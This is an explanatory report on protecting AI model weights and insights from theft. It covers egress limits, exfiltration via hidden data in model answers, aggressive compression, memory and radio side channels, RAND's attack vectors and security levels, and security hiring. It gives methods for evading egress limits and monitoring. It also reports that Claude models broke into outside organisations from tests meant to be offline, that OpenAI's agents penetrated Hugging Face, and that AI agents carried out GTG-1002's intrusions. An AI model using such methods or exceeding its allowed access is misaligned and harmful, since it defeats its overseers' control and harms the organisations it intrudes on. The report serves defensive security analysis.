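If developers keep their most capable models private and protect the public ones better, copiers will have fewer easy options. Most companies would probably settle for copying a weaker model. An intelligence service that wanted a private model's hacking abilities would have to break in, recruit an insider or wait for a public model to catch up.

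## Moving stolen weights out of a data centre

An intruder who reaches a private model's weights still has to get the files out. These files are much larger than the documents Linwei Ding took from Google, so a thief has to send either a conspicuous amount of data at once or a little at a time for months. Developers can exploit this by setting an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time.

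### How size turns into time

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, or individual weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it over a connection of 1 gigabit a second in about 4.4 hours. If outbound data were limited to 10 gigabytes a day, copying it would take 200 days. The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases lasted 122 days before discovery, so more than half of those intruders would have been discovered before they finished copying the file.

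A thief who could compress the file sixteenfold would need to move only 125 gigabytes, which would take 12.5 days under the same limit. Most of the spies in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for longer than that. The file may also start out smaller, because developers often compress models to a half or a quarter of their size to make them cheaper to run. A quarter-size file would take 50 days to move without further compression.

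### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These limits cap the rate at which data can leave the secure computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic. Anthropic gave no figure for the cap, but expected to lower it over time until a thief would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected, even after compromising much of the company's network.

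To set a limit, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped the staff who look for intruders. In its longer report on ASL-3, Anthropic called the limits an experimental control and said it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. It listed advanced persistent threats as out of scope for ASL-3, along with insiders whose jobs give them access to the systems that process the weights.

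Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which introduced these safety levels, reached version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic leaves some details of its current protections out of the public edition of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid informing attackers. Outsiders therefore can't fully judge how the egress limits have developed since 2025.

### Why serving the public complicates a limit

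A cap of 10 gigabytes a day might suit a research cluster, but it would cripple a popular service. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. At 30 kilobytes per person, that comes to 3 terabytes a day, more than the entire model in the example. One image per user would increase the traffic about fiftyfold.

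The developer can inspect outgoing traffic to check that it looks like answers to customers. Brown and colleagues therefore suppose that a thief who had taken over the server would hide pieces of the model inside ordinary answers to accounts he controlled. They estimate the number of days he would need as:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the amount of data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the theft takes T days and the chance of detection each day is p, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

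The paper's upper estimates for a model of 1.8 trillion parameters are 200,000 accounts and a tenth of each answer. With these values, the formula gives the following times.

| What the average user receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
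| Text, an image, voice and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Assuming a 0.1% chance of detection per day, Brown and colleagues find that compression raises the thief's chance of success against the text service from about 0.25% to 83%. The detection rate is little more than a guess, and it doesn't rise with the amount of data sent, although a real defender would be more likely to notice heavier activity. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than any single figure.

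Based on the table, a practical defence would be to keep the language model's weights on servers that send out only text, and to produce images, voice and video on separate machines. Brown and colleagues also recommend this. Compressing the text before it leaves would let the developer lower the limit on outgoing data further without turning any customers away.

### How far a thief could compress a model

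A developer compresses a model to run it more cheaply, so the compressed version has to work well without further training. Developers have therefore usually shrunk models no more than about fourfold. A thief can compress a model further, because he can repair the damage afterward by training it on his own computers. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2 series. They compressed each one, trained it again and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

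The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 56.5% originally and 54.9% after compression from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. (The paper calls this sixteenfold compression, but the figures give nearly fourteenfold.) The repair used 1 billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data. A model with random weights learned nothing useful from the same training, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

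The model with 7 billion parameters lost much more. Its score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at about 3 bits per weight and to 48.5% at 1.5 bits. An existing compression method did just as well at about 3 bits. The larger model received only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller one, which may explain part of the loss.

Brown and colleagues claim in their abstract that attackers could compress a model 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". Their test results support the lower end of that range for one very small model. The higher figures depend on Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta, whose weights stayed numerically close to the originals even when compressed to 0.1 bits each. But Brown and colleagues did not test the compressed Llama on any task, so nobody knows whether it still worked.

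If leading models compress like the 7-billion-parameter one, a thief who wanted to keep most of the quality would need about 3 bits per weight. The theft in the example would then take 38 days instead of 12.5. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, which would shorten the theft. The formula also leaves out the computing power needed to compress a huge model on the victim's own servers, which the defender might notice.

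### Three ways to protect the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights. One was to make a model harder to compress by training it to have fewer similarities between rows of weights, which compression exploits. This made compression only 3 to 10% harder. Even a 10% larger file would delay the 12.5-day theft by little more than a day.

The researchers also examined a defence that keeps changing the weights while the model runs. Some pairs of weight tables affect the model's answers only through their product, so the server can rotate one table and adjust the other to compensate. The answers stay the same, but pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. However, the product doesn't change, so a thief can use it as a reference to realign the pieces. They recovered one layer easily this way, although recovering the whole model at once was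 much harder. Adding noise made realignment less accurate, but it lowered the exam score by 6%, and a skilled thief could filter out simple noise. The defence might slow a thief down, but it is not enough by itself.

The most promising defence in the paper was a forensic watermark, which hides in the weights a record of when and where a copy was made. Adding one to a single layer took 0.1 seconds, and the researchers could still read the whole record after training the model further. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it, and they report no test of whether it survives their own heavy compression.

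A watermark cannot stop a theft, and investigators need the stolen weights to read it. If a criminal published the model, investigators could use the watermark to identify the server it came from, but they would have nothing to examine if an intelligence service kept the model to itself.

### Hiding the weights in GPU memory

An egress limit controls what leaves the developer's network. In a shared data centre, a thief might avoid that network by reading the weights from the memory of the GPUs (the chips that run the model) or from the connection between a GPU and the rest of its server. *CloakLM*, published in June 2026, covers attackers who do this from a neighbouring machine or with a device attached to the hardware. They capture only raw data, but they can work out where it belongs in the model because serving software normally stores models in large unbroken blocks.

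The CloakLM software scatters the blocks around the memory, loads the layers in random order and fills the connection with meaningless traffic. Its developers tested it on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from captured memory without the software, but not even 64 megabytes with it. With the extra traffic, copying 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds.

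These protections did not measurably slow the models' answers, but they added about 9 seconds to loading the smallest model and 36 seconds to loading the largest. Each reshuffling of the memory took between 1.5 and 3 seconds. Reshuffling very often slowed the service, but reshuffling once every 1,500 processing steps did not.

An intelligence service could spend far longer than eight hours on the puzzle and might find a better method, so the tests show only that CloakLM makes known attacks harder. CloakLM also relies on the server's operating system and drivers being secure, so it would not help against the thief in Brown and colleagues' paper, who has already taken over the server.

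A tampered chip could in principle send weights out by radio, avoiding the network. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this over Wi-Fi with two small radio boards. Leaking the largest model, which was 22 megabytes, took about two hours. At that speed, 2 terabytes would take about 20 years, so the method is a more realistic threat to small devices with built-in models than to a data centre.

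### Encrypting weights while the model runs

Developers can encrypt weights in storage and during transfer, so that a stolen file is useless without the key. But the GPU has to use unencrypted weights to calculate an answer. Confidential computing limits who can reach them during the calculation. The server's processor and GPU create a protected area, encrypt the data that passes between them and shut out the cloud provider's management software. Before releasing the key, the developer can require attestation, in which the hardware supplies signed proof of the software it is running.

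A large model runs on many machines, and one machine without confidential computing breaks the protection for all of them. According to *CloakLM*, even the largest protected system covers only a single rack of machines, and the usual connections between racks fall outside it. The weights also remain unencrypted in the GPU's memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The hardware controls which programs may read that memory, but someone with physical access to the chip might bypass this control. *CloakLM* cites slowdowns of roughly 10 to 20% and says that most AI services run without confidential computing.

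*AI Security Priorities* describes further obstacles, such as managing keys on a large scale and investigating an intrusion when staff cannot look inside the protected area. The experts consulted for the paper still ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the priorities they considered, and a secure weight module eighth. This module is a proposed tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations, with only a narrow interface to the outside. It would remove most of the software that an attacker could exploit, but developers cannot rely on it yet.

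### When an egress limit buys time

An egress limit helps only if the defender finds the intruder in the time it adds, so a developer should base the limit on the model's compressed size. The limit would have to be about 1 gigabyte a day to keep a 125-gigabyte file from leaving within 122 days. Half of the espionage intrusions in Mandiant's cases lasted longer than 122 days, so the developer also needs alarms that don't depend on how much data leaves, such as one for an unfamiliar account reading the weights.

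Developers have to send complete models to new serving sites, and researchers copy checkpoints between clusters, so some connections must carry terabytes and cannot be held to the limit. An intruder who gained control of one of these connections, or of the system that enforces the limit, could copy the model at full speed. Anthropic said in its 2025 report that it was still reducing exceptions and bypasses to its security controls.

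The cloud provider's staff may also be able to get around the limit. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no more secure than the companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic requires those companies to use equivalent controls, but this addresses the objection only to the extent that they comply.

Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive and carrying it out. A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes. Brown and colleagues exclude this kind of theft from their calculations. The developer has to prevent it by other means, such as controlling who can connect a drive and requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, as Anthropic does. Traffic limits also do little to protect algorithmic insights, which can fit in an ordinary email.

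## Which routes to model weights matter most

A developer can close one route to its model weights and still lose them by another, so it has to decide which routes to close first. The public cases help, but they cover only attacks that someone noticed. RAND's estimates of what different attackers can do are broader, but they are based on experts' opinions.

### What the cases have in common

No developer is known to have lost its weights in any of the 13 cases below, so the last column is a judgement about whether an attacker who got in the same way could have reached the weights.

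| Case | Way in | Time before discovery | Who noticed | What the intruders took | Could this route reach weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Operation Aurora (2009) | Link to a malicious web page | Unclear, perhaps six months | Google | Intellectual property, reportedly including login code | Yes, through a researcher's computer |
| SolarWinds (2019–20) | Back door in a software update | Almost nine months after customers began receiving it | FireEye, a customer | FireEye's attack tools; access to about 100 companies and nine US agencies | Yes, if the software ran near the weights |
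| XZ Utils (2021–24) | Fake volunteer who gained control of a project | Five weeks after the first malicious release | A Microsoft engineer, by chance | Nothing known | Yes, if the back door had reached the developer's servers |
| LiteLLM (March 2026) | Malicious version of a package | About 40 minutes online | An outside researcher, by chance | Credentials | Indirectly, through the credentials |
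| Microsoft, Storm-0558 (2023) | Tokens forged with a stolen key | At least a month | The State Department, a customer | Email from 22 organisations | Yes, if the key covered the storage |
| Microsoft, Midnight Blizzard (2023–24) | Guessed password on an old test account | About seven weeks | Microsoft | Executives' email; access to some source code | Yes, through a forgotten application |
| OpenAI's internal chat (2023) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Details of model design | Only as a first step |
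| OpenAI, Hacktron's test (2026) | Flaw in forum software, then tokens with too much access | Not public | The testers reported it | Very little, by their account | Indirectly, through the code |
| Anthropic, Cathedral's test (2026) | Flaws in suppliers' office software | Not public | The testers and, in part, Anthropic | Sales, staff and IT records | Not shown |
| Google, Linwei Ding (2022–23) | An employee's own access | About 18 months | Google | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and supercomputers | Yes, if his account could copy them |
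| OpenAI, Abdulrahman Alfozan (2026, alleged) | Audio recorder in a conference room | About two days for the device that staff found | OpenAI | Recordings of meetings | No, only insights |
| GTG-1002's victims (2025) | AI agents using common attack tools | Not public | Anthropic, whose model the agents used | Credentials and account data | Yes, from a poorly protected system |
| Hugging Face (2026) | Malicious dataset | A few days at most | Hugging Face | Internal datasets and credentials | Yes, if the same servers held private models |

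An outsider exposed the intruders in five of these cases: SolarWinds, XZ Utils, LiteLLM, Storm-0558 and GTG-1002. In five others, the victims detected the intruders themselves. Hacktron and Cathedral reported their own intrusions, although Anthropic says it had already noticed part of Cathedral's activity. Nobody has said publicly how OpenAI discovered the 2023 breach.

Two of the five outside discoveries, XZ Utils and LiteLLM, were accidents. FireEye and the State Department owed their discoveries more to care than luck, because each had staff who checked something slightly odd and knew how to investigate it. Thirteen well-documented cases are not a fair sample of all intrusions, but the pattern is similar in Mandiant's much larger set, where victims found the first evidence themselves only about half the time.

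Only four of the cases clearly began with a software flaw. In most of the others, the intruders misused something the victim trusted, such as a signed update, a volunteer, an old account or an employee. The intrusions that lasted longest also looked the most like normal activity. Ding copied text from documents he was allowed to read, and SolarWinds' customers installed the back door as part of a routine update. Noisy malware and fast AI agents were detected within days. XZ Utils is the exception. Its back door was discovered within five weeks of release, even though the person who planted it had worked patiently for two years.

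Most of what the intruders took was far smaller than a model, but Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes from Mercor. If that unverified claim is true, criminals have already moved a model's worth of data out of an AI industry company.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that could help someone steal weights. The authors put them in nine categories:

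- running unauthorised code
- stealing or guessing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system, for instance through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as flaws in the software that runs models
- unusual access to data or networks, including wiretaps
- physical access
- supply-chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

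*Securing AI Model Weights* normally includes an attack vector only if there is evidence that someone has used it successfully in the real world. The exceptions are a few vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and some that several experts said states had used in secret. Even military takeover has a precedent, since soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup.

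*Securing AI Model Weights* also divides attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC). The last column below counts the vectors with an estimated chance of success above 60%.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Vectors above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | 0 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | 2 |
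| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | 13 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups | 18 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 29 |

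According to Nevo and colleagues, the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The classes describe individual operations, so the same intelligence service might attack one company at OC4 and another at OC5.

In its announcement of the study, RAND (2024) gave the example that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software or hardware that runs AI models, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

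Each percentage is the estimated chance that one operation, using one method, succeeds against an average technology company with basic protection. An operation counts as successful if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if he doesn't steal them. The estimates also account for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

A theft usually takes several steps. If an attacker needed four, each with an 80% chance of success and independent of the others, the theft would succeed about 41% of the time. But an attacker can try again. Someone with a 30% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender who notices the first will be harder to surprise, but the calculation shows why a persistent group is dangerous even when each attempt is likely to fail.

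### Where greater resources matter most

For some methods, extra money and staff make little difference. RAND estimates that deceiving employees works about half the time for an amateur and more than 80% of the time for a criminal group, which leaves a state little room to improve. The six vectors below show much larger differences between classes of attacker.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
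|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an employee | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Compromising suppliers of services and equipment | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Placing a candidate in a job | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
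| Reaching a network with no outside connection | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

Bribery becomes practical at OC3, probably because a criminal group with a million dollars can offer enough to tempt an engineer. A lone hacker with $10,000 usually cannot, and would also have to find a willing employee without being reported.

Attacks on suppliers also become much easier at OC3, which fits what happened in 2026, when the criminal group TeamPCP compromised one programming tool after another. A state can go further and tamper with equipment before it reaches the customer. RAND cites Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the company, which let them read other governments' messages for decades.

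Less secure copies of the weights include backups, old checkpoints and files a researcher meant to delete. Finding them depends more on time than on brilliance, so a team of 100 people with a year to search has a large advantage. In one of RAND's examples, attackers got Uber user data from backup databases in a less protected environment than the main one.

A single zero-day costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million on the open market, so a criminal group can afford one or two, while a state can build up dozens. RAND notes that a Chinese law requires people who find software flaws to tell the government before telling the software's maker. Two independent layers of protection might stop an attacker who can break one of them, but a state with 50 zero-days can probably break both.

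North Korea's remote workers suggest that RAND's estimate for OC3 is low. A state runs the scheme, but placing a candidate requires only a convincing applicant and the patience to wait until he has useful access, and a criminal group could manage both. Getting a job close to a leading model's weights would be much harder.

To attack a network with no outside connection, hackers must bring malware in and carry data out by other means, usually on USB drives. RAND cites a study of 17 sets of malware built for this over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. Such networks are also less isolated than their owners intend. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on classified networks.

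### The five security levels

RAND's security levels (SL) match the attacker classes, so a system at SL3 should probably stop most OC3 operations. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

SL1 stops little more than amateur attacks. It consists of ordinary good practice at a modern company: two-factor login, restricted access to sensitive files, access logs and commercial security software.

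SL2 requires the company to keep weights only on servers and to track every copy. Employees need physical security keys for sensitive actions, and outsiders test the company's defences. RAND still considers insiders one of the biggest risks at this level, because SL2 does not try to stop them.

At SL3, even authorised employees work with the weights through an interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company runs a programme to detect insider threats, checks its suppliers' security and routinely searches its premises for hidden devices. It also needs two independent layers of protection, so that a single flaw does not expose the weights.

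SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware, because a state may be able to bypass any program the company uses. RAND recommends hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing and a ban on personal devices near the weights. The company also vets its investors, occasionally tests employees' integrity and increases the number of independent security layers to four.

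SL5 requires eight layers and, except when the model is serving users, a completely isolated network. Nobody may be alone with the equipment. SL5 is also defined more cautiously than the other levels, as one at which a company could "plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority state operations. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, that some of the necessary technology might take about five years, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

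RAND has since worked on the hardest part, protecting a model while people are using it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a purpose-built SL5 data centre with data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and critical components mathematically proven to work as intended. The design limits connectivity, and operators cannot easily change the software, so it may suit a government better than a company that updates its products every few weeks.

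### How far to trust the estimates

RAND's estimates are informed judgements, not measured success rates. They draw on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from leading AI companies, and six government specialists in national security. The experts gave scores, commented on drafts and discussed them in workshops, though most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND rejected opinions that contradicted known cases and otherwise chose a score near the middle of the experts' views.

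The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals, and about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about states, physical attacks and human intelligence, so the estimates are least reliable for the attackers that worry AI developers most. They disagreed even more about defences. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also argued about whether a developer must restrict access to its weights to a few dozen people at most, and whether limits on outgoing data work at all.

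Several cases fit RAND's scores well. RAND gave OC4 attackers a 40 to 60% chance of success with password guessing. Midnight Blizzard used it successfully against Microsoft, but Storm-0940's agents failed. The SolarWinds attack supports the very high score for attacks on suppliers.

RAND gave OC4 attackers only a 20 to 40% chance of obtaining a secret, such as a signing key, that undermines a whole login system, yet Storm-0558 did this to Microsoft. One success does not disprove a low estimate. For a developer that rents Microsoft's cloud, the same event would also count as an attack on a supplier, which is how RAND lists it, and RAND gives that route an over 80% chance of success.

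Eavesdropping looks easier than RAND thought. RAND gave OC3 attackers, including insiders, a 20 to 40% chance of success, but Alfozan allegedly recorded meetings for weeks with cheap equipment. RAND gave distillation the same chance for both OC3 and OC4 attackers, but if Anthropic's account of 2026 is right, several companies distilled its models on a huge scale. The low estimate may still be correct for a copy that matches the original's abilities, which is closer to what RAND was estimating.

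AI agents are the biggest reason to treat the 2024 scores as out of date. The classes are based on the assumption that more attacks require more people, but Artex lets a few operators run many attacks at once. OpenAI's agents found a way into Hugging Face's dataset system without an expert directing them, which is close to what RAND thought an amateur would rarely manage. RAND warned that its scores for social engineering, password guessing and AI-specific attacks could change very quickly.

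RAND also gave reasons it might have underestimated states from the start. They probably have methods that outside experts don't know about, and reusing a flaw they have already found costs them very little. But leading developers have better protection than the basic level RAND assumed. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing routes than for predicting whether a particular developer will lose its weights.

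### Why insights need different protection

In work for RAND in 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to algorithmic insights. They found 44 attack vectors in nine categories and defined five insight security levels (ISLs) against the same five classes of attacker. A developer that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights than its insights can choose, for example, level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

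The two studies differ most on attacks through people. RAND's 2024 study gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of getting closer to weights through bribery or extortion. In the 2026 study, the experts considered human intelligence and weaknesses in the developer's own staffing and procedures highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee can unintentionally reveal an insight in a conversation or a conference talk, but a model's weights can be a trillion numbers, too many to reveal that way.

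A developer also defends insights by dividing them up so that few people or computers hold a complete one, whereas it would gather weights in a few guarded places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalisation and consider it the central principle of insight security. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and separate network segments, which a normal company could manage. ISL4 and ISL5 may require shielded buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

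Protecting insights at the top security levels is therefore likely to be a greater burden than protecting weights, because the restrictions affect daily research instead of a few servers. The public cases suggest that the theft of insights is also the more immediate danger. Ding and the hacker who read OpenAI's chat both took insights, and Alfozan allegedly recorded discussions that would contain them. The two kinds of theft overlap, since stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

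### The public record on stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no theft of weights on the public record as of December 2025, and no developer or government appears to have confirmed one since, despite the many intrusions of 2026. In February 2026, Google's threat analysts said they had not seen an advanced persistent threat group attack a leading model directly. Their statement covers only what Google could see, and it may not count indirect approaches such as SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI's staff.

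On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper also cited security assessments that warned of significant risks from Chinese and other state-sponsored hackers. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to it.

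If the two people are right, the companies could probably stop many criminals and some insiders but not a standard operation by a leading state. That is plausible, since Anthropic excluded advanced persistent threats from the scope of its ASL-3 protections in 2025, and RAND found in 2024 that leading developers had not fully adopted even its most urgent recommendations.

A single level describes a company's security only crudely. A company might limit outgoing data, which RAND expects to be done in hardware only at SL4, and still fall short of SL2 because of forgotten accounts. RAND says that its levels are not a formal standard, so two assessors could reasonably place the same company at different levels. It is not publicly known who made the assessments or how much of each company they examined.

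### What a lack of evidence shows

The lack of reported thefts is more reassuring if the public would be likely to hear of one. Suppose someone initially saw a 30% chance that a state had stolen a leading model. If four out of five such thefts became public, the lack of any report should lower that figure to about 8%. If only one in five became public, it should fall only to about 26%. These numbers are invented, but the second case is presumably closer to the view of RAND's national security experts, because few of the state attacks they knew of had become public.

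Unlike intelligence services, which have no reason to reveal a theft, criminals usually need someone to know what they have. A criminal group that stole weights would probably threaten to publish them, offer them for sale or use the model in a way that others noticed. The lack of any such case is fairly good evidence that criminals have not stolen a leading closed model recently.

The victim may stay quiet too, as OpenAI did for over a year after the 2023 breach of its chat system. *AI Security Priorities*, which drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, ranked better incident sharing as its second most important priority. It envisages AI developers, other companies and governments exchanging reports through trusted channels. That would help defenders even if the public learned nothing more.

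A developer can also miss an intrusion that its own systems recorded. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) described how Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. The first breach happened in April 2026, but Anthropic found it only in late July, when it audited its tests after learning what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. It had run 141,006 such tests. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic "found these hacks because they started looking for them". Unlike a state group, the models were not trying to hide from Anthropic.

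The lack of public reports of stolen weights is some evidence that such thefts haven't happened, for two reasons. Weight files are large, so their theft is more likely to be discovered than a theft of insights. The distillation campaigns also suggest that the Chinese companies involved did not have the weights, since a company that could run Claude itself is unlikely to have gone to such trouble to query it. But the campaigns are weak evidence about intelligence services, which might keep a stolen model to themselves.

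On balance, the record makes frequent thefts by criminals unlikely. It cannot rule out a small number of successful thefts by states.

### The main routes for each class of attacker

RAND's percentages would be lower for a developer close to SL3 than for the average company RAND had in mind, but the order of the routes would probably change less. The rankings below combine those percentages with the public cases and consider how the attacker would get such a large file out, a step where many otherwise successful intrusions could fail.

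**For OC3 attackers**, the most important route is an insider who can already open the weights, whether he acts alone or takes a bribe. His activity looks normal, and he may be able to carry the file out on a portable drive instead of sending it through a monitored network. Ding's case shows that an employee can copy files for a year without being noticed, though he took only documents.

Stolen credentials rank second. Criminals collect them in huge numbers through phishing and poisoned packages, such as the one that hit LiteLLM's users. Most will belong to people who cannot copy a model, and a criminal group that finds a useful one must still get past the limits on outgoing data. Flaws in the software that runs models rank third, but they could soon rank higher as AI agents get better at finding them.

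**For OC4 attackers**, the most important route is through suppliers, especially the cloud provider that controls access to the developer's storage. RAND estimates that this route has a more than 80% chance of success, and state groups have already used it in the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 intrusions. Developers can do little to fix a supplier's security. The route also suits an intelligence service with many targets and a limited budget for each, because developers share suppliers.

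Valid credentials that lead to a forgotten account or a spare copy of the weights are a close second. Midnight Blizzard used this approach at Microsoft, and a similar group could look for an AI developer's many old checkpoints. Recruiting an employee is third because, although it avoids many technical defences, the employee may refuse and report the approach, or agree and later confess. Zero-days are fourth because they mostly provide a way in, and the attacker still needs credentials afterwards. State groups that prefer to attack network appliances would rank them higher.

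**For OC5 attackers**, the main difficulty is copying the weights and removing them unnoticed. Getting in is easier, since RAND gives them more than an 80% chance of success with 20 of the 38 vectors. The best route is probably an insider working with a hacking team. A placed or recruited engineer can explain how the monitoring works, create an exception to a limit on outgoing data or carry a drive past the guards, while the hackers alter the logs. A state that can spend years on one target can wait for the engineer to be promoted to a suitable job.

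Tampering with chips, servers or the cloud provider's own systems comes second, because it works below the level a developer can normally inspect. A large stock of zero-days combined with physical access comes third. Together they could let an attacker defeat several layers of protection and eventually cross into an isolated network. A company cannot easily defend against all of this alone. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a government strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance, ahead of every technical measure.

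An armed break-in ranks last, although RAND estimates that an OC5 operation would have a 60 to 80% chance of stealing the weights this way. The developer would know immediately that someone had taken its weights, and its government would probably have a good idea who did it. A state would have reason to accept that only if it needed the model urgently and no longer cared about secrecy.

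## How AI developers staff their security teams

A limit on outgoing data gives a developer more time to find an intruder, but the developer still needs staff to look for one. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertised for such staff in 2026. The advertisements describe the staff each company wanted, which may differ from the staff it has, but they show in fair detail how each company divides the work.

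### What each job involves

Detection and response engineers write the rules that trigger alarms and investigate the alarms that follow. OpenAI's August 2026 advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Detection and Response* covers employees' computers, login systems, rented clouds and the low-level software of servers. In one week, an engineer might rewrite a rule that gives too many false alarms, trace a strange login, and spend the remaining days persuading another team to make its new product log what investigators would need. The State Department's alert on unusual mailbox access, which exposed Storm-0558, came from this kind of work. OpenAI offered the job in Sydney, Tokyo and Singapore, where the working day covers much of the night in California.

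Threat intelligence staff study the groups most likely to attack the company. In Anthropic's June 2026 advertisement *Security Engineer*, their tasks include analysing malware and attackers' servers, sorting reports from governments and other companies, and writing detection rules from the results. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Threat Intelligence* also covers people who misuse the company's models. The SweetSpecter case shows why one team might do both, since the servers behind the phishing emails led OpenAI to the group's ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI first heard of those emails from an outside source, and keeping such contacts is part of the job. For a senior post in February 2026, Anthropic wanted someone with 15 years' experience whose contacts would tell them when another company had been hacked and share the technical traces of the attack.

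Anthropic makes threat hunting part of the same engineer's job. A hunter starts with a guess about what an intruder might have done. For example, if someone had copied Midnight Blizzard's method, an old application with permission to read the model store might have become active again. The hunter searches the logs for such an application and can turn the search into a permanent alarm, even if none turns up. Hunting is the main way to find quiet intruders, such as those who used BRICKSTORM.

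Insider-risk investigators look for employees who misuse their access. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* describes a technical role that supplies evidence to the legal and personnel departments. Anthropic also wants someone who can question suspects. In what appears to be a copy of its advertisement for an *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence*, the company asks for at least five years of experience conducting investigative interviews. Linwei Ding's case required both technical and interviewing skills, because he misled Google's investigator and only the logs revealed his earlier uploads.

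A red team attacks its own company to find weaknesses before someone else does. OpenAI's job posting *Security Engineer, Offensive Security* asks for seven years of such work or exceptional achievements, and the role includes exercises in which attackers and defenders work side by side. Anthropic's posting with the same title also covers attacks specific to AI systems. Hacktron and Cathedral did this work from outside the companies in 2026, and their success suggests that the companies' own testers had missed the routes they used or had not yet got to them. OpenAI now wants to automate much of the work. Its *Offensive Security Agent Engineer* posting, from July 2026, describes a job building AI agents that attack its systems continuously, with people approving any dangerous step.

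Infrastructure security engineers build the defenses that the other teams test and monitor. They divide networks, make credentials expire sooner, decide which machines may install outside packages, and limit outgoing data. The malicious Axios package reached OpenAI's signing process through a weakness in infrastructure security.

The alleged recorder in OpenAI's conference room shows why physical security needs investigators as well as guards and badges. OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* handles months-long cases that combine computer evidence, physical evidence and interviews. Its *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* protects unreleased hardware, using visitor logs, shipping records and data from suppliers. OpenAI would accept a background in counterintelligence for either job.

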